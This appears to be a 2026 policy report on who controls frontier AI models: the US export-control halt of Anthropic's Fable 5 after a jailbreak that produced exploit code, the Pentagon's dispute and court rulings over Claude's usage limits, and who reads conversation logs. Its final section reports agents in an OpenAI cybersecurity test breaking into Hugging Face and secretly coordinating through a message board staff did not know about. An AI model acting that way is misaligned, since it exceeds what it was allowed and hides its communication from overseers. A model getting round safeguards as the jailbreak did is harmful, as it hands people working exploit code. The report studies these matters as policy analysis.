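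The order's legal basis was strongest when applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Giving them direct access to the weights is probably a release of technology, while letting the model answer an outside user's question probably is not. But Rozenshtein noted that excluding foreign staff might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that had alarmed the government.

In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), four House members from both parties also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets for controlling emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He was comparing the letters with ordinary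 licence applications, so he largely did not address whether the process for emerging technologies applied.

No court appears to have ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel it, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that Amazon's method was too minor to justify recalling a model. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested could also write the same demonstration code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.

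In a statement that Rozenshtein quotes, however, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, also agreed with the administration at first, according to the law firm Steptoe. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter, partly because people who defend software need to find flaws too.

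Anthropic had a commercial interest in its conclusion, but it tested named public models, so others could repeat the test. The government published no comparable evidence. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes the government's assessments of models. A reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards had led to the order, but according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved versions and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

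### How access came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let the company provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Lutnick's second letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 but, on paper, not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards that the company had made for the public.

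The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Lutnick's public conditions were fairly general. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious activity it found, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

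Anthropic announced that, working with the government, it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with them, and some of its computing capacity.

These terms let the government influence how a model behaved, as well as stop it. Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned in July. Anthropic, not officials, had made the change, but it did so while it needed their permission to sell the product. In a letter published on 3 August, five senators, including Kelly, asked what legal authority covers changes that officials request under threat of export controls, and how a company can appeal (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026).

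### What the government could and could not control

The Commerce Department's order stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every cloud in one evening. The department needed no technical access because Anthropic's engineers carried out the shutdown. By contrast, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can each stop Claude only on their own machines, and Anthropic's directors have to persuade or replace executives who resist them.

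The order depended on Anthropic's compliance. The company has its offices and most of its leaders in the United States and was preparing to sell shares there, so it could hardly risk prosecution. A thief with a copy of the weights would have had no such reason to comply. The order also could not affect Chinese models whose weights people had already downloaded. The senators worried that customers would switch to those models if the US government could withdraw American ones without notice.

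Anthropic's American employees could still use the models, so a government worried about what a developer does internally would need a different kind of order, and probably a different law.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes, so it could not have used a shareholder vote to take a model off the market. Jassy's call to Washington apparently had far more effect than a shareholding could, even if Kessler is right that officials decided on their own assessment.

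### Which state bodies have a hold on a frontier model

At least seven public bodies in the United States and Europe have some access to frontier models or power over them, counting each American state as one body. The table leaves out procurement and military use. It also omits the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the White House offices that took part in the dispute, because no published rule makes any of them responsible for approving models.

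| Body | Kind of access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Stop; can also exclude foreign staff | Export law, on disputed authority |
| CAISI, its testing centre | Use, for tests before release | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Use, for tests before release | Voluntary agreements |
| European Commission | Use and read, for evaluations; stop within the EU | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |
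| California | Read reports | Law, since January 2026 |
| New York | Read reports | Law, from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Read reports; require outside audits | Law, from January 2027 |

None of the seven is known to hold a copy of a closed frontier model's weights. The two testing bodies have the most practical experience with the models but no power to block one. Both worked with Anthropic to attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Together with outside firms and Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours on this work.

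The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU's AI Act lets it request access to source code, and to the model through the developer's interface, for these evaluations. In October The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the act's exemption for research put tests of unreleased models, which the fewest people can see, outside the Commission's powers.

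State laws in the US mostly require developers to provide information. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Officials may learn from these reports that something went wrong, but receiving them does not give officials the power to switch a model off.

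### Voluntary testing under the threat of an order

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. The government would also help choose "trusted partners" to receive them early. The executive order included no mechanism for stopping a release, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) noted, and the Commerce Department used export law instead.

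Anthropic had already cooperated with the kind of testing the scheme envisaged. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government several times of Fable 5's release date and that officials had not objected. Three days after the launch, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. Taking part in voluntary tests therefore did not protect Anthropic from a later order, though a formal licence might have.

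Refusing to take part could now be riskier still. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. Someone familiar with the June decision had already told Axios it was "a de-facto licensing regime".

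OpenAI's next release suggests that the warning had an effect. On 26 June, after a government request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step towards broader release. It had received no published order, so its compliance was legally voluntary, but a competitor had just lost its best product for two weeks.

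The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The audits could let more outsiders examine these companies, though how much they learn will depend on what each company lets them read and test.

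### China

China's government also has legal means of access to developers' systems. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm, and inspectors can require it to explain its training data and methods. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work, although no published case shows officials using it to take a model's weights or secretly alter a model. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's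 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. It would control overseas deployment of restricted models but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs, a kind of access that Lutnick's order treated as an export.

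## The Pentagon's dispute over control of Claude

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was an Anthropic customer and ran copies of Claude on classified networks. In early 2026, the department and Anthropic were in dispute because the department wanted the company to drop two limits on how it could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it from its supply chain as a security risk. Two courts then had to consider how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivering it, and they reached opposite results under different laws.

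### Two limits on use

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic made for national security work and supplied through partner companies. In July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the order, Judge Rita Lin noted that the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it Top Secret clearance. The Pentagon had not identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

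Customers agree to a usage policy, a list of things they may not do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable, though he thought such weapons might one day be essential. He had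 offered to help the Pentagon improve them, but it had not accepted.

### From "all lawful uses" to exclusion

In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to every supplier. His memo told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days, according to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*. Under such a clause the law is the only limit, and Amodei objected that the law allowed too much surveillance.

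The US military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the distrust. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns about Claude's part in it with the defence software company Palantir. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the episode made officials wonder whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the exclusion, that the company had no objection to this use of Claude.

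On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

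The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that work with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Formal notice arrived on 4 March. That same day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon then gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

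### Who controls a copy on a classified network

Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might contain back doors.

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, contradicted this in a sworn statement. He said Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and then has no access to it. The company cannot see what officials ask, alter the copy, send it an update or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the customer has to install it in place of the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before officials approve it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) therefore argues that the company can influence the Pentagon's use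 of a model only before deployment.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the government was well placed to prove him wrong because it had the deployed models and was auditing Anthropic's technology for intrusions. It gave Lin no evidence against his account. By August, she wrote, it had backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's concession and its failure to rebut Ramasamy are good evidence that Anthropic had no remote switch for the copies on classified networks.

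The government had a better argument about how Anthropic makes the models. Michael's memo also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic cannot alter a copy it has already delivered, but it changes both whenever it trains a new version. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* similarly argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk for the military even if it never intends sabotage.

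### Restrictions that come with the model

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, divides Anthropic's restrictions on Claude into three kinds in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, such as those for help making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles such as balancing helpfulness against the risk of harm. The third kind of restrictions is outside the model's weights, in monitoring software and the usage policy. Lin's order describes how they differ between the public Claude and the Pentagon's version.

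| Restriction | Public Claude | Claude Gov on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Claude refuses some tasks | Claude can still refuse tasks, though Anthropic trains it to accept more national security work |
| Monitoring software | Can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Users agree to follow it | The Pentagon's partners agree to follow it, but Anthropic cannot enforce it technically |

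The two disputed limits were in the usage policy. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could not have stopped it and might never have found out. The limits restricted what the Pentagon was authorised to do with Claude but barely affected the Pentagon's practical control of it.

The Pentagon had reason to fight hard over the clause even though Anthropic could not enforce it. Government lawyers and contractors generally try to comply with contracts, and a breach could have given Anthropic grounds to sue or to withhold its next model. Officials may also have worried that Anthropic would train the same limits into a later version, where they would no longer depend on anyone following the contract.

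The D.C. Circuit took this worry seriously, writing that restrictions encoded in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin describes an incident of this sort in 2025, when the commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome.

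The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic trains differently, but it shows that choices a developer makes for the general public can unintentionally obstruct officials. A health agency can usually wait for engineers to fix the problem, whereas soldiers in the middle of an operation may not have time.

### The California ruling

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, and each had to be challenged in a different court. Lin considered a 2010 procurement law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August she ruled that the law was aimed at covert acts, which did not include openly insisting on contract terms. She wrote that many suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having questioned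 the Pentagon and publicly refused its terms.

Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage, since they had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and had kept negotiating after the designation. They were also discussing how to use Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy. This last point is not conclusive, because an agency could sensibly use a model to look for software flaws without wanting to depend on its maker in combat. Michael's memo is stronger evidence for her view, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

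The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin also rejected the government's claim that the matter had been too urgent to hear Anthropic first. She wrote that future models might contain vulnerabilities, but that the Pentagon decides when to deploy them and so had time to hear the company's side.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

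On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. The definition covers the possibility that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use.

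The majority held that such manipulation does not require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that, out of concern for human life, trains a model to refuse a task can pose the same legal risk as one that does so to help an enemy.

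Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A copy that nobody replaces will keep behaving the same way while other models improve. Open-weight models can catch up with closed ones within months, so a military that kept the same copy of Claude for years could end up with a worse model than one its opponents could download.

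The amber argument establishes that the Pentagon needs new models, but not that it has to accept whatever Anthropic puts in them. It can test a new version and keep the old one while it decides. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its existing tests were inadequate. Experiments on hidden behaviours suggest that tests can miss what a developer deliberately hides, but this is a problem with every developer's models. The majority was more concerned with restrictions that Anthropic openly admits to, which are much easier to find because testers can give the model a restricted task and see whether it refuses.

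The majority also accepted that no measure less intrusive than a full exclusion was reasonably available, as the law required. If the Pentagon had only cancelled its own contract, Claude would have remained inside products that contractors sell to the military. The judges thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin, applying a similar requirement, had found no sign that officials considered any alternative, and thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with subcontractors.

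The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential, rather than for campaigning for AI regulation. But it said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law's narrower definition.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it must also mean an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

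Ordinary software updates support Henderson's reading. Each one changes a product's design to change how it works, so almost any supplier could be said to "manipulate" its product in the broadest sense. The law therefore needs some limit, and Henderson supplied one by narrowing the definition itself. The majority's reading relies more on the requirements that an exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be reasonably available. These requirements offer a supplier little protection if judges largely defer to the defence secretary on national security.

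The wording also gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "adversary" in the older law but "any person" in the newer one, which suggests that it wanted to cover more than enemies. An open restriction can also stop a system at a critical moment, as a hidden one can. But a customer knows about an open restriction before relying on the product and can buy something else, while a saboteur's victim has no warning. That seems a good reason for the law to treat open restrictions and sabotage differently.

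Henderson also considered Anthropic's replacement, which would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny. Unlike most customers, the Pentagon can stop other companies from using a supplier's product in their work. This gives it much more influence over a developer's terms than the value of its own contracts would.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour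 of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the court acts. The position is still much as MeriTalk described it after the courts' preliminary rulings in the spring: defence contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but can use it elsewhere, and other government agencies can continue to work with Anthropic.

### An hour, a month and a year

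Anthropic's sworn account and the majority's reply can both be true, because the Pentagon controls the copy of Claude it has today and Anthropic controls what the next version will be like.

If officers began using Claude on a classified network for something the contract forbids, Anthropic could do almost nothing within an hour. It probably wouldn't know, and if someone told it, it could only object. The Pentagon could continue or switch off its copy. In June, by contrast, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 for every customer in under five hours, which it could do because it was providing that model as its own service.

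Michael argued that Anthropic had wanted a say even at this speed. He said its leaders had told officials on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic denied seeking any role in approving operations. Even if Michael is right, the call would have determined whether the use was authorised, not whether the software worked. Only a refusal that Anthropic had already trained into Claude could have interfered with the use within the hour, and the company could not have added one to the copy that day.

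Within a month, Anthropic could withhold a new model or sue for breach of contract. The Pentagon could reject a new model if it disliked the test results, or start moving work to another supplier. It probably could not finish the move in that time, since it allowed itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military during the changeover, which suggests he knew a sudden end would be disruptive.

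Over a year, Anthropic's influence is much greater. It may train several new models, decide which tasks each one refuses and choose whether to sell them to the military. The Pentagon can keep its old copy, but that copy will fall behind newer models. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic within a year, but the new supplier would then control how its own later models behave.

The Pentagon could reduce this dependence by training an open-weight model for itself. It would then control both its current copy and the next version, as long as it had the engineers and computers to do the training. But it would start from a weaker model, because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The Pentagon would still have to choose between having the best model and controlling how it changes, even if it excluded one developer.

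### What other developers agreed to

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. That week, xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful uses" for Grok on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contract, which allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. The company said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, largely by referring to existing laws and policies. Critics objected that the contract would therefore allow anything those laws allow. In early March, OpenAI said it was adding an explicit ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including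 through personal data bought from commercial sellers. Amodei had described such purchases as a gap in the law.

OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has more practical control over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In that case, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI the kind of continuing technical involvement that Michael wrongly said Anthropic had.

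Lin recounts that Amodei called OpenAI's safety software "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Amodei had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. But outsiders cannot check whether the software could block a forbidden use, or whether OpenAI would let it do so during a military operation.

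## Who reads the records of what people ask and models do

Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept to its contract, because it could not see what officials asked the copies of Claude on classified networks. Most customers' requests, by contrast, go to machines owned by the developer or a cloud company, which usually keeps a record of them. Anyone who can read that record learns what the customers are working on and may be able to act on it.

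### What a log holds and who opens it

The log of a conversation normally contains the user's messages and files, the model's replies, the time and the account. When a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks through other software, the log can also include the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote. Developers keep names, email addresses and payment details in separate account records. In the United States, police generally need a search warrant for the conversations, while a subpoena can be enough for the account details.

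Software usually scans conversations first for signs of misuse, and people see a small share of them. OpenAI has said that authorised staff, and outside service providers bound by confidentiality, can view conversations for purposes such as investigating abuse, so some readers may be contractors. Anthropic describes stricter rules for business customers' data from its strongest models in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. By default, none of its staff can read these conversations. If the software flags one, a "small set of approved reviewers" can open it, and a separate log that they cannot alter records their access.

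Reading the logs gives a developer power over its users because it can act on what it finds. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 times, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. The users whose bans were reversed had lost access to Claude in the meantime. The 11% rate probably doesn't apply to the other bans, since people running fake accounts have little reason to appeal.

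Someone who reads a log can also use the information in it without the user finding out. If a drug company's chemists ask a model to help explain a failed trial, anyone who opens the conversation could learn of the failure before the company's shareholders.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, and the plaintiffs argued that this was destroying evidence.

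In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws. By 13 May, according to Wang's *Order* (2025), the company still had not said whether it would do either voluntarily. The *Order* therefore directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

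According to OpenAI, the order covered ordinary subscribers and people using the free version, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose agreements barred the company from keeping any data. When these users deleted a conversation, it disappeared from their screens, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate store, which it said only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

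OpenAI (2025) objected on 3 June that the order threatened the privacy of "hundreds of millions of users" and that no evidence justified it. The district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

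The two sides later agreed to end the duty from 26 September, after 136 days. The terms are in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the output of accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains that the news organisations had chosen. Most belong to small news sites, but the list includes Deccan Herald, an established Indian newspaper. The news organisations had thus got OpenAI to continue keeping records on particular users who were not part of the case.

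Under the preservation order, users could no longer permanently delete their conversations, so others, such as a later court, a hacker or a dishonest employee, might still obtain them. The order did not give the news organisations access to the deleted conversations.

### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The news organisations gained the right to read logs through a separate dispute over a sample of 20 million conversations. According to OpenAI, these were consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, before it had to save deleted ones. OpenAI had agreed to provide a sample of this size with identifying details removed, but then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

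Wang rejected that proposal, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI had argued that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. But the news organisations could hardly check a selection made by their opponent, and conversations that reproduce no articles can also be evidence, for instance of how rarely ChatGPT reproduces them.

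On privacy, Stein distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whose calls the government wiretaps, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The users had not chosen to share them with The New York Times, but courts often make businesses disclose customers' records in civil cases, and a protective order limits who may see these. A greater weakness is that the users had no lawyer of their own in the dispute. They depended on OpenAI to argue for their privacy, and OpenAI also wanted to keep damaging evidence from its opponents.

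Even a small share of ChatGPT's conversations can include many people. OpenAI's side told the court in January 2025 that it retained "many, many billions" of conversations. If the sample came from 20 billion, each conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Somebody with 100 conversations would have a 9.5% chance of having at least one in the sample, and somebody with 1,000 would have a 63% chance. Removing names helps, but people also tell chatbots about their jobs, families and illnesses, and these details can identify them.

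Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, bringing the total to 108 million. The additional logs all date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models repeating protected books and articles.

On 9 July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented its ability to search its training data. One of their lawyers, Steven Lieberman, accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to an Associated Press story in the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. The court does not appear to have ruled on these allegations. When only the owner of a log can search it, a judge has to rely largely on the owner's account of what is in it.

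### Government demands for user data

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of the demands they get from police and other government bodies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the first half of 2026, while the newest report Anthropic listed in July covers the second half of 2025.

| Requests received | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
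|---|---|---|---|
| For conversations or files | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| For account details only | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 309 to 794 in six months. In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 requests for conversations, affecting 84 accounts, but for only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its requests for conversations and for 7 of the 20 about account details. It also received seven requests to preserve data while an agency sought legal authority to see it.

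The table leaves out demands under US national security law, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025 and Anthropic reported 0–99 for all of 2024, so either company may have received none.

These demands are few for services with so many users, and they account for only a small part of what developers disclose from their logs. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Anthropic sent 15,079, most of them after software matched an upload to an image already known to be illegal. What outside authorities learn from the logs therefore depends more on what developers choose to look for than on the number of warrants.

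The companies' rules also give them some discretion over what they disclose. OpenAI requires valid legal process before it gives a government user data, unless it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Anthropic has a similar policy for government requests and promises to notify users where it can. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, Anthropic's consumer privacy policy since 8 July 2026 also lets it share conversations with police on its own initiative, based on a "good faith belief" and without a court order. Business accounts are exempt.

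The counts also exclude civil cases. OpenAI (2026) has a separate procedure for lawyers who want a user's data for a lawsuit, and says it will tell the user first where it legally can. The New York Times case alone gave private parties a claim to 20 million conversations, far more than 84 accounts are likely to contain.

### Thirty days of Fable's records

Some businesses avoid this problem by paying for zero data retention, which means the developer deletes each request once the model has answered it. Anthropic withdrew that option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it released them on 9 June 2026. It would instead keep everything customers sent to these models, and the models' responses, for 30 days. The rule applied on every cloud, although records from customers using Claude through Amazon or Google stayed on those companies' machines.

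Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. A user may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, or split a spying campaign into steps that each look harmless. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot connect them. Anthropic also said it had seen people misuse its models through stolen customer accounts, which it found hard to detect without keeping records.

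Many customers objected to the rule. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because letting Anthropic store proprietary data would violate privacy rules such as the EU's GDPR. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. The share prospectus discusses the issue as a business risk. Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with some unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

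After talking to more than 100 business customers, Anthropic gave way in early September and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This system keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls and lets the customer decide who reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring without keeping customers' data a few weeks earlier.

Anthropic was still introducing the new system in phases in November. According to its *Covered Models* page, 30-day retention remains the default for Fable models, including the new Fable 5.2. Eligible companies can use them with zero retention for now, but Anthropic can withdraw this option if it finds misuse. Its instant filters still apply to everyone.

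Under the new arrangement, fewer people at Anthropic will know what its customers do, and whether the monitoring works will depend on who is misusing the model. A bank whose password has been stolen has good reason to investigate a warning. But if the bank's own managers approved the misuse, the people reviewing the warning would work for those managers.

### Who knew about OpenAI's agents in July 2026

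Logs also record what models do when no customer is involved. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had been leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. Staff later said the agents had worked together in this way for months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

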